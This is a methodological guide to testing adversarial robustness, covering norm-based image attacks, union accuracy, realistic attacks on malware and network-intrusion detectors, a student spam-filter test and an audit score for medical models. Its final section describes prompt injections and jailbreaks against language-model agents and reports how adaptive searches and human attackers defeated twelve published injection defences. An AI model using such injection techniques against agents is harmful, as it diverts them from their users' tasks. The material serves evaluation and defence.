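| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twelve values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| *Budget* | *0.031* | *0.5* | *12* |

Some robustness does carry over with certainty, because every change δ to d values satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

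If an image has no adversarial example within ℓ2 0.5, it has none within ℓ∞ 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Conversely, robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to ℓ2 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

This calculation can show that a test is redundant. *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, evaluates models under budgets of 2/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1 together. An ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so the ℓ2 budget already allows every change that the ℓ∞ budget allows, and the three tests cover only two distinct threats. The paper's other set of budgets (8/255, 1.5 and 12) avoids this problem because an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which is more than 1.5.

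### How much robustness carries over in practice

Trained networks often do better than these guarantees. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained one CIFAR-10 network on ℓ2 attacks and another on ℓ∞ attacks, then tested both on 12 attack types. These are some of the accuracies:

| Test | Trained on ℓ2 (%) | Trained on ℓ∞ (%) |
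|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.08 | 85.53 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 70.02 | 59.36 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.38 | 50.98 |
| Colour shifts (ReColor) | 33.69 | 56.27 |
| Small displacements of pixels (StAdv) | 0.79 | 6.34 |

The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks keeps 59.36% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, only about 11 points below the network trained against ℓ2 attacks. But both networks fail almost completely when the attacker moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, and an evaluation limited to ℓp norms would not have shown this failure.

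### Other norms

AutoAttack has versions for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so testing a second norm may only require changing the norm and ε. PGD needs more care under ℓ1. The steepest ℓ1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient, so altering 200 values takes at least 200 steps.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, fixed this with an attack called SLIDE, which changes every value whose gradient is above a chosen percentile. At the 99th percentile, each step changes about 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The attack also skips values that are at 0 or 1 and can't move further.

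A model can also mask its gradients under one norm and not another. Tramèr and Boneh found this in an MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attack can't raise them above that threshold. Although an ℓ2 attack could, the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. The network had high accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, but only 11.3% once the evaluation included gradient-free attacks. Anyone who trains an MNIST model on ℓ∞ attacks should therefore include a gradient-free attack when testing it under ℓ1 or ℓ2.

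### Rotations, translations and warps

Rotation and translation are the easiest changes to test properly, because an evaluator can try nearly all of them. Tramèr and Boneh allow shifts of up to three pixels in each direction and rotations of up to 30 degrees. The shifts give 7 × 7 = 49 positions, and rotating in steps of two degrees gives 31 angles, so each image has 1,519 versions, including the original. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies every version correctly.

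Carlini and colleagues recommend this test for defences that claim general robustness and point out that gradient masking can't affect a brute-force search. The result is exact for the grid tested, although a finer grid could still find more errors. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, this attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.7% on clean images to 5.9%. Training on ℓ∞ attacks raised accuracy under this attack to only about 9%.

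Rotating or shifting an image leaves empty areas at its edges that the code must fill. Tramèr and Boneh note that black filling makes the altered CIFAR-10 images easy to detect. A defence could exploit this by switching to a special model whenever it detects black corners. Repeating the test with a different filling, such as a reflection of the image, can help check for this. The permitted angles must also preserve the label, since a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9.

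Warps that move each pixel separately have too many combinations for a full search. StAdv uses gradients to find a displacement for every pixel, with a penalty that keeps neighbouring displacements similar. ReColor does the same for colours. Both need the same convergence and masking checks as PGD.

### Patches

In a patch attack, the attacker can change a small area of the image as much as they like but nothing outside it. This models a sticker more closely than any ℓp limit does. A 5 × 5 patch covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but each of its 75 values can take any value between 0 and 1, so the change can have an ℓ2 length of up to 8.7, more than 17 times the usual ℓ2 budget.

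The evaluator can use PGD with the gradient set to zero outside the patch and no ε limit inside it. The patch's position also matters, and a 5 × 5 patch fits in 784 places. To save computation, the evaluator can first try every fourth row and column, which leaves 49 places, and then search around the most damaging ones. An image counts as broken if a patch in any permitted place causes an error. The patch must not change the true label, which it can do on small images by covering the object or, on MNIST, by closing the gaps in a 3 to make an 8.

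This procedure makes a new patch for each image. Someone printing a sticker needs one pattern that works in many images, so a project that claims its attack would work physically needs to optimise one patch over a set of images, with varying positions and lighting, and test it on different images.

### Common corruptions

Blur, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression can cause errors without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing general-purpose defences on common corruptions and on Gaussian noise of increasing size. The evaluator applies each corruption at several strengths and reports the average accuracy. Because this is an average-case test, a good score is evidence of how the model performs in ordinary conditions and can't support a security claim.

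Some attacks imitate corruptions, so their names can be confusing. ImageNet-UA, a set of attacks by Kaufmann and colleagues, includes snow, JPEG and elastic distortions, and the attacker optimises each one to cause an error. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the ℓ2-trained network had 24.59% accuracy under the snow attack. Accuracy on images with random snow is a different measurement, so a "snow" column in a table needs a label that identifies which one was measured.

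### Union and average accuracy

With results for several threat models, an evaluator can combine them in two ways. Let a_ik be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under every change found within threat model k, and 0 otherwise. For N images and K threat models,

$$A_{\text{union}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_k a_{ik},\qquad A_{\text{average}}=\frac1{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_{ik}$$

Union accuracy counts an image only if the model withstands all K threats on it, just as a per-image worst case does for several attacks within one threat model. It can never be higher than the lowest single accuracy. Average accuracy can hide a complete failure, as these invented results show:

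| Model | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | Rotation and translation (%) | Average (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 18 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 43 | 46 | 38 |

Model A has the better average, but an attacker who can choose the kind of change will fool it on 82% of images, compared with 62% for model B. Tramèr and Boneh therefore consider the union more suitable for security. The average makes sense if each image faces one kind of change at random. It also depends heavily on which tests are included, since adding an easy one raises the average. Adding a test can only lower the union or leave it unchanged.

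Published results show the same reversal. Dai and colleagues compared two ways of training a CIFAR-10 network to resist four attack types. One method had higher average accuracy than the other (58.85% versus 54.18%) but lower union accuracy (34.92% versus 37.44%).

Union accuracy can't be calculated from the separate accuracies. If a model scores 60% under ℓ∞ and 70% under ℓ2, its union accuracy could be anything from 30% to 60%, depending on how far the errors overlap, so the code has to save the result for each image under each attack. Readers should also check how a paper defines the term, because *Generalist++* (2025) uses "Union" for the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. In this example the average is 65%, which is higher than the true union accuracy could be.

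A model with high union accuracy may still fail when an attacker combines two kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh tested this with attacks that split the budget, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted ℓ∞ noise. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% against the union of the two to 62.6% against these combined attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10 made less difference (61.1% to 58.0%), and a linear model helps to explain why. If a mixture consists of a share β of change δ₁ and a share 1 − β of change δ₂, it shifts the score by

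$$w\cdot\big(\beta\delta_1+(1-\beta)\delta_2\big)=\beta\,(w\cdot\delta_1)+(1-\beta)\,(w\cdot\delta_2)$$

This is a weighted average of the two separate shifts, so it can't exceed the larger one. A rotation doesn't add a fixed amount to each pixel, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

### Why one model may not resist everything

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, robustness to one kind of change rules out robustness to another. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the class most of the time, and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it.

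Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.02 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier can use the strong feature alone, or it can add up the weak ones and take the sign of the sum, which is right 97.7% of the time. The attacker has either an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 or an ℓ1 budget of 2:

| Classifier uses | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ 0.04 (%) | ℓ1 2 (%) |
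|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |

With the ℓ1 budget, the attacker can change the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can shift the sum of the weak features by only 2, which is small compared with the sum's mean of 200. The ℓ∞ budget barely lets the attacker move the strong feature, but it allows a shift of 0.04 in every weak feature, which moves the sum by 400. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this data can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, and a classifier that always gives the same answer reaches 50%.

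Real images are far more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh say that results on such simple distributions need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their experiments also showed a trade-off, but a much milder one. On CIFAR-10, separate networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 4/255 and ℓ1 perturbations of size 2000/255 had 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against the attacks they were trained on. Without a trade-off, a single network could have reached 66.2% union accuracy, but the best one reached 61.1%.

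### Attacks the developer did not foresee

Developers can't train a defence on attacks that nobody has invented yet. Kaufmann and colleagues designed their attacks to measure how well defences work against unfamiliar changes, so the test is only valid if the defence wasn't trained on them. Dai and colleagues include eight of these attacks in their results. Across all 12 attack types, the ℓ2-trained network had an average accuracy of 44.25%, but its union accuracy was 0.10%. The ℓ∞-trained network had an average accuracy of 48.66% and a union accuracy of 1.31%.

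*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) was the largest comparison of this kind at the time. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark divides a model's accuracy by that of a small network trained on that exact attack, then multiplies by 100. A model with 40% accuracy scores 50 if the small network has 80%. The best model averaged 67.76 over all attacks, but no model scored above 3.30 on its own worst attack.

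The benchmark's developers correctly describe this as worse than random guessing, because a model that gives every image the same label would score at least 10. But the strongest attacks in the benchmark far exceed the usual budgets, reaching 0.1 in ℓ∞ (about 25/255) and 2.5 in ℓ2, so the score of 3.30 alone doesn't show that the models fail at ordinary strengths. The later union accuracies of 0.10% and 1.31% are better evidence that they do, because those tests used ℓ2 0.5, ℓ∞ 8/255 and medium settings for Kaufmann's attacks.

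The two rankings also differed greatly, with the three best models on the worst-case score placing only fourth to sixth on the average. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mostly because of elastic distortions. A project that uses average robustness to decide when to stop training could therefore end up with a model that is less robust in the worst case.

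### Recent training for several threats

Training on several attacks at once is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of computation and the gains are still modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several specialised networks, reports 18.23% union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on CIFAR-100, against 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, it reports 39.65%, against 37.52% and 35.84%.

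Dai and colleagues instead add attacks one at a time, as a developer would when new ones appear. Retraining only on the newest attack lowers the network's accuracy against earlier ones. In their experiment, a network trained on ℓ2 attacks lost 24 points of accuracy against them after retraining on StAdv. Adding a penalty on the distance between the logits of clean and attacked versions of the same image reduced the drop to under eight points.

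The penalty also seemed to help against unfamiliar attacks. With it, a network trained only on ℓ2 attacks improved from 2.08% to 48.23% accuracy under StAdv, and from 1.24% to 31.27% union accuracy over four attack types. But with a weaker penalty and 12 attack types, union accuracy was only 5.94%. A union score can't be interpreted without knowing which attacks it covers.

The StAdv gain needs a stronger test, because Dai and colleagues ran StAdv for only 20 steps in this experiment, while they used the full AutoAttack for the ℓp norms. Their penalty is also similar to adversarial logit pairing, whose apparent robustness disappeared when Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran PGD for longer. The gain may still be real, and checking it with a longer StAdv run would take little compute.

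### When the wider test is necessary

An ℓ2 attack that exceeds the ℓ∞ budget doesn't refute a defence that claims only ℓ∞ robustness. Carlini and colleagues defend such narrow claims because they are precise enough to test. They ask for wider tests only when a defence claims to improve robustness in general, and they describe adversarial training as aimed at one specific threat model. The trade-offs that Tramèr and Boneh found are another reason to accept narrow claims, since requiring every defence to resist every change would exclude useful work on single threats.

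How much testing a claim needs therefore depends on its wording. A claim of "accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255" needs testing under only that threat model, but "a robust classifier" in the title or abstract needs testing under several, even if the methods section mentions only ℓ∞. A security claim also needs testing under several if the real attacker could change the input in other ways. For example, someone who can put stickers on a road sign can also turn the sign, so testing only one of these changes would miss an easy attack.

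### Choosing two or three threat models

A small project should start with the primary threat model, because it follows from the project's claim. The second threat model should permit changes that the first excludes, and the norm inequality can show whether it does before any attack is run. Rotation and translation are a good third choice for most images, since the search is simple and needs no gradients. If the attacker can physically reach the object, a patch test is more relevant than a second norm.

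The Minot State project could use these settings on 1,000 of its MNIST test images:

| Threat model | Attack | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.15 | PGD with 100 steps and 10 random starts | 1 million gradient steps |
| ℓ2, 2 | The same, plus a gradient-free attack | 1 million gradient steps, plus the second attack |
| Shifts of up to 3 pixels, rotations of up to 30° | Every combination on the grid | 1.5 million predictions |

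Tramèr and Boneh used the same ℓ2 budget on MNIST, and neither norm region contains the other. The project would report clean accuracy, the three separate accuracies and the union accuracy, and put any corruption results in a separate table.

If the project also develops a defence, it should keep at least one of these tests out of training and tuning. Carlini and colleagues warn against training on the tests of general robustness, because testing a model on rotated digits after training it on them shows little about how it handles changes it hasn't seen.

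## Applied classifiers whose inputs must stay valid

An attacker who can edit an image file can change each pixel separately and still have a valid image. Attackers can't change the inputs to most applied classifiers this freely. A malware detector, for example, uses numbers extracted from a file, but the attacker has to change the file itself, and the altered file must still run. Altered network traffic must still follow its protocol, and a reworded spam message must still include the payment instructions.

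### Changing the features and changing the object

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the real objects the problem space and the lists of numbers that represent them the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a feature vector x = φ(z). PGD and similar attacks look for a change δ that makes the classifier get x + δ wrong, but a real attacker needs a transformation T of the object that makes the classifier get φ(T(z)) wrong.

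For software, the feature mapping φ usually has neither an inverse nor a gradient. DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps, records which of many components an app contains, such as permissions, web addresses and strings. The classifier's weights show which components would make an app look harmless, but not how to build a working app that contains them.

Real changes also have side effects. Suppose an attacker wants to add a feature that lowers an app's malware score by 0.8, but the code that contains it also needs a new permission, which raises the score by 0.3, and a web address, which raises it by 0.1. The score then falls by only 0.4. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, and the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance for every app.

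They list four kinds of constraint that anyone designing such an attack should write down. The examples here are invented:

| Constraint | What it specifies | Malware | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | What the attacker can change | Can add code but not remove any | Can replace or insert characters and words |
| Preserved semantics | What must still work | The app still steals passwords | The reader still learns which number to call |
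| Plausibility | What must look normal to a person | The app doesn't request dozens of odd permissions | The text still reads like a message |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Which ordinary filters the change must survive | Removal of unused code | Spelling correction |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define semantics as preserved if the original and the altered object both pass a set of tests. Judging whether the altered object is plausible often requires people.

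A feature-space attack is still useful as a first step. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the feature vector fools the classifier. This condition is not sufficient, because there may be no object with the required features. It becomes sufficient if the attacker can produce every permitted feature vector, as with the pixels of an image file.

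Pierazzi and colleagues attacked the Android malware detector DREBIN with working apps to show that the constraints on real apps don't protect malware detectors. They collected pieces of code from harmless apps, chose those that most lowered the malware score, and inserted them into malicious apps until the detector classified the apps as harmless. The added code never runs because it sits behind conditions that are always false, but that a code-analysis tool can't easily recognise as false. Each piece could add at most one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous.

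The attack succeeded on every app that the code-insertion tool could modify, against both DREBIN and a version hardened against feature-space attacks. This is strong evidence against both detectors, although it leaves out apps on which the tool crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues ran the altered apps on an emulator only to check that they installed and started. Their main argument that the malicious functions survive is that the attack removes nothing and the code it adds never runs.

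### A network flow that can't exist

Intrusion detectors often classify flows, which summarize one conversation between two computers. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that an attack must respect the numerical bounds, categorical relationships and functional dependencies of a flow's features. An ℓ∞ attack on the feature vector ignores the relationships and dependencies.

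Suppose a detector computes a score for each network flow by dividing each feature by the top of its range, multiplying it by a weight, adding up the results and subtracting 1.2. It raises an alarm if the score is positive. The table shows an invented malicious flow and three altered versions. The first altered version comes from FGSM at ε = 0.1, the same ℓ∞ budget as in *FortiNIDS*, a study of intrusion detection for smart cities.

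| Feature | Range | Weight | Original | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Extra packets and delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 0–100 | −1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Packets | 0–1,000 | +2 | 40 | 0 | 59 | 40 |
| Total bytes | 0–1,000,000 | −1 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 20,760 | 20,000 |
| Mean bytes per packet | 0–1,500 | +2 | 500 | 350 | 352 | 500 |
| TCP | 0 or 1 | +1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
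| UDP | 0 or 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Score* | | | *0.51* | *−0.17* | *0.25* | *−0.07* |

FGSM gets past the detector, but with a flow that can't exist. It has 120,000 bytes in zero packets, a mean of 350 bytes per packet, and a protocol that is nine-tenths TCP and one-tenth UDP. (Without clipping, it would have −60 packets.)

A real attacker might be able to delay and add packets, but not remove any without breaking the attack. A TCP packet is normally at least 40 bytes. Within the same budget of 0.1 per feature, the best such attacker adds 19 of these minimal packets and stretches the flow to 12 seconds. The score falls only to 0.25, so the detector still flags the flow. A project that counted the FGSM result as a successful evasion would make the detector look weaker than it is.

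The last column shows the opposite error. The attacker sends the original packets but delays the last one until a minute has passed, and the detector misses the flow. This changes the scaled duration by 0.58, almost six times the budget of ε = 0.1, but the attacker only has to wait 58 more seconds. A test that allows only valid changes but keeps this budget would therefore make the detector look stronger than it is.

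The budget should come from what the attacker can do to the traffic. Pierazzi and colleagues also consider a maximum feature-space change less relevant for attacks on real objects. A sound test of this detector would work as follows:

1. List the real actions open to the attacker, such as delaying, padding or adding packets, with a limit for each.
2. Search over those actions instead of over the features.
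3. After each action, recompute all the features with the same code that the detector uses.
4. For the flows that evade the detector, generate the traffic on an isolated network and check that the malicious activity still works.
5. Extract the features from the recorded traffic and classify them again.

A project that can't generate traffic can stop after the third step, but it should describe its result as an attack on flow records. Fixing the protocol and recalculating the mean removes the most obvious errors, but a record with consistent numbers may still not match any working attack.

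*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) reviews earlier studies of intrusion detectors and concludes that most don't explain how they preserved the dependencies between features. This is the reviewers' judgement, and they give no count.

### The Minot State spam test

The second experiment by Hummel and colleagues avoids impossible inputs because every altered message is real text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to separate spam from ordinary messages ("ham"), using a public collection of 5,574 text messages. On 558 test messages, it caught 66 of the 71 spam messages and wrongly flagged two of the 487 ham messages.

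They then made the same kinds of edit to each of a small set of spam messages. They replaced some characters, so that "network customer" became "netw0rk cust0mer", then added stray spaces and finally a polite closing phrase. In most of the displayed examples the spam probability barely changed, and no message went from spam to ham.

The character substitutions had the opposite effect on one message, raising its spam probability from near 0 to nearly 1. The model had already missed this message before any edit, so it can't count as a success for the attack, and it can't count as evidence of robustness either.

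Hummel and colleagues write that the result "does not imply that transformer-based spam classifiers are broadly robust", and that these edits weren't enough to change the labels of the displayed messages. They suggest a follow-up that tests more messages, counts label changes and compares the model with simpler ones.

They conclude too confidently that robustness depends on the type of data. The digit classifier failed under attack and the spam classifier did not, but PGD used the digit classifier's gradients to choose each change, while the spam edits were fixed in advance. The spam test is closer to adding random noise to the digit images, which is also a weak attack. The results would probably have differed even if both models were equally fragile.

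The small sample is a separate problem. If none of ten randomly chosen messages changes label, the true rate for those edits could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If the project tested all 66 detected spam messages and none changed label, the limit would be about 4%. But a larger sample wouldn't measure the effect of edits that the project didn't try.

### What a search would add

A search uses the model's responses to choose edits for each message. Pierazzi and colleagues describe a text attack that estimates each word's importance by removing the word and rescoring the message. It then changes the most important words by swapping in similar-looking characters or words with similar meanings. An attacker with full access to the model can use gradients to find the important words instead.

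If a message has 20 words, each with five possible replacements, there are 147,350 ways to replace one to three words. The Minot State test tried one version after each of its three stages. A simple search needs about 35 calls to the model. It uses 20 to rank the words and up to 15 to try replacements for the top three, keeping the best replacement each time. This search can miss successful combinations, so a more thorough one would keep several promising versions of the message at each step.

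Such a test needs limits that keep the message useful to the spammer. One message in the project includes the claim code KL341. If the attack changes the code, the victim can't use it, so codes, links and phone numbers have to stay the same. The evaluator can also limit the number of changed words, then ask a few people who haven't seen the originals what the sender of each message wants them to do. An attack succeeds only if the message evades the filter and still makes sense.

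The Minot State project could run this search on all 66 detected spam messages and report how many still reach the reader as usable spam. If the search caused a hypothetical 20 of them to be classified as ham, recall under attack would be at most 46 of 71, or 65%, down from 93% on the original messages. Recall is more informative than accuracy here because the 485 correctly classified ham messages would keep overall accuracy at 95%.

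### How common these flaws are

Similar problems occur in published security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers published at four leading security conferences over ten years. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the ten flaws the review covered.

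The review found that 47% of the 30 papers used laboratory-only evaluation with no discussion of practical limits, and 17% had an unsuitable threat model, meaning that they didn't consider attacks on the machine learning itself. Each flaw affected more than half of the papers if those in which it was only partly present are included. The 47% and 17% figures also appear in a shorter version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024).

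The percentages come from security papers that Arp and colleagues chose for their prominent use of machine learning, so they are not estimates for all applied work. The counts are probably conservative, because the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt when the text was unclear. Arp and colleagues also contacted 135 authors. Of the 49 who replied, 92% agreed that laboratory-only evaluations are frequent in security papers.

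Arp and colleagues also show how laboratory data can distort a result. Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of 13 small neural networks, computes 115 features for every packet. On recorded traffic from a simulated infection, it caught 88.2% of malicious packets at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A simple rule that checked only for an unusual number of packets in a ten-second window caught 99.6%. The simulated attack was conspicuous enough for this rule to find, although an attacker could evade the rule by sending packets more slowly. A robustness test that starts from such traffic has the same problem.

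Some recent papers also use weak attacks. *FortiNIDS* ran PGD for only ten steps, with settings chosen for comparability rather than attack success. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) combines FGSM-based attacks with XGBoost, a model made of decision trees. *Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome*, a study of brain networks in children, uses FGSM to test the robustness of all its deep-learning models. These examples don't show how common the practice is.

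### A clinical security score

A combined score can hide a weak attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* tests whether language-model agents can carry out a written security audit of medical prediction models. The audit produces a Security Posture Score from 0 to 100, and a model with at least 80 points receives the verdict "production". These are the results for a breast-cancer classifier built with XGBoost and trained on FGSM examples:

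| Part of the score | What it measures | Weight (%) | Result (0 to 1) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | How well the model still ranks patients by risk after the attack | 35 | 1.000 | 35.0 |
| Membership inference | Whether an attacker can tell whose records were in the training data | 25 | 0.983 | 24.6 |
| Calibration | Whether predicted probabilities match outcomes | 20 | 0.544 | 10.9 |
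| Boundary walk | How many small steps towards a patient of the other class change the prediction | 20 | 0.999 | 20.0 |

The total is 90.41. Only the FGSM test and the boundary walk measure resistance to altered inputs, and both are weak.

XGBoost has no usable gradients, so Michael Eniolade's audit uses the gradients of a logistic regression trained on 30% of the training data. This makes the test a transfer attack from a very different model. Eniolade acknowledges that the perfect FGSM result could mean either that adversarial training worked or that the logistic regression never found a harmful direction and the changes were effectively noise. He writes that the evaluation can't distinguish between the two. Later in the study, however, he treats the same result as confirmation that the defence is effective against this attack.

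The verdict depends on which explanation is right. If a better attack reduced the FGSM result from 1.0 to below 0.70, the model would fall under 80 points and lose its "production" verdict. An FGSM result of zero would leave it with about 55 points, in the "not recommended" range. A search that queries the XGBoost model directly would be a better test, and it would take little computation with 114 test patients and 30 features.

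The FGSM formula also scores models too high. It subtracts the drop in AUROC from 1, where AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The study states that a fall from 1.0 to the chance level of 0.5 gives a result near zero, but the formula gives 0.5. A model whose AUROC fell that far would still receive half of the 35 points.

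The boundary walk can miss errors close to a patient's record because it moves only towards one patient of the other class. An undefended logistic regression scored 0.974 on the boundary walk but 0.004 under FGSM, which almost completely reversed its ranking of patients.

The attacked records may also be impossible. FGSM changes each breast-cancer feature independently by up to 0.15 in its original units, even though the radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus are related. A change of 0.15 is negligible for an area of several hundred but larger than a typical smoothness value of about 0.1. In the study's intensive-care data, the eight features include age and sex, and FGSM shifts sex by a fraction of a standard deviation even though it is a categorical feature.

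Eniolade lists further omissions, including poisoned training data, theft of the model and adversarial examples transferred from other kinds of model. The audit covers only logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, so it would need changes before use on the deep networks common in radiology. Nobody has independently peer-reviewed the paper that introduced the score. Two of the three agents completed all their audits correctly, which shows that they followed the instructions but not that the instructions describe a good security test.

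A hospital using a score like this should look at each part separately. Protecting the training data doesn't stop an attacker from changing a diagnosis, so good privacy can't compensate for poor resistance to altered inputs.

### Testing the whole system

In an applied system, the components around the classifier can make an attack easier or harder. Arp and colleagues warn that imprecise parsing and feature extraction can let an attacker hide malicious content. For example, if a scanner fails to unpack an attachment, the malware inside never reaches the classifier, so making the classifier more robust doesn't help.

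Preprocessing can also stop an attack that would have fooled the classifier without it. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Android malware detectors that adds features to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions. A simple check for unused permissions can remove many of these additions. But preprocessing can cause errors too. In the Minot State project, the model missed a message in its original form. A text-normalisation step undid the character substitutions made to that message, and the model missed it again.

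The evaluator should therefore submit complete objects at the point where an attacker would, and record what happens at every stage. Here are invented results for 200 malicious files that the system detected before the attack:

| Stage | Files remaining |
|---|---|
| Altered by the attacker | 200 |
| Still run and do their damage | 160 |
| Also classified as harmless by the model alone | 120 |
| Also classified as harmless after preprocessing | 50 |
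| Also missed by human reviewers | 45 |

The attack succeeds on 60% of the files when the evaluator tests only the classifier, but on 22.5% when they test the full system. The 22.5% figure is an underestimate if the evaluator didn't adapt the attack to the preprocessing.

Human review needs a separate test because it usually covers only some of the inputs. If analysts see only the files that the model flags, they can't catch a malicious file that the model classifies as harmless. In the invented example, they caught five such files only because they also checked a random sample.

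Reviewers also have limited time. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. With 100 harmless inputs for every attack, reviewers get 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. A trial where half the cases are attacks would make the reviewers' task look much easier than it is. The evaluator should instead mix the altered files into a realistic workload, without telling the reviewers which they are, and count how many the reviewers stop.

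## Language-model projects tested on a fixed list of prompts

Hummel and colleagues chose their spam edits before they knew how the classifier would respond. People who test chat models, or the filters and agents built on them, often do the same on a larger scale. They send a published list of attack prompts, count how many succeed, and conclude from a low count that the system is secure.

Most of these prompts are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model answer a request that its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against the user's wishes. Injections are most dangerous when the model is an agent that can send messages or delete files.

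A fixed list of prompts has the same weakness as a single FGSM run. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 Mini on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where injected text is meant to divert an agent from its tasks. With no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack text succeeded 0% of the time. An automated search that adjusted the text after each attempt reached 75%. A student who added a filter to this model and ran only the standard attack would also have measured 0%, and could easily have credited the filter.

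### What changes when the input is text

Text has no agreed equivalent of ℓ∞ 8/255. The size of an edit doesn't determine how much the meaning changes, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. In a jailbreak test, the attacker can usually write anything, so the threat model needs to limit which text the attacker controls, what they see after each attempt, and how many attempts they get.

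Success is also harder to define for a chat model than for an image classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. A chat model answers in free text, so someone has to decide whether the answer gives the attacker what they wanted. Most projects use a judge, a second model that labels each answer as harmful or harmless, but the judge also makes errors.

Automated attacks are also less dependable against language models. PGD is more effective than anything a person could do to an image by hand, but Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that change the wording directly. Skilled people often succeed where automated methods fail. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

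### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used a gradient method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack, a search in which a language model proposes new versions of the most promising attempts, and human attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

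Eight of the defences were tested against the search on AgentDojo. In the table, the agent is Gemini 2.5 Pro for every defence except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model trained to resist injections. Usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | What it does | Usefulness (%) | Success of the standard attack (%) | Success of the search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
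| None | | 74 | 30 | 100 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 75 | 28 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73 | 21 | 95 |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 72 | 26 | 94 |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 59 | 28 | 90 |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 39 | 15 | 90 |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 39 | 0 | 71 |
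| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 58 | 0 | 89 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 73 | 5 | 96 |

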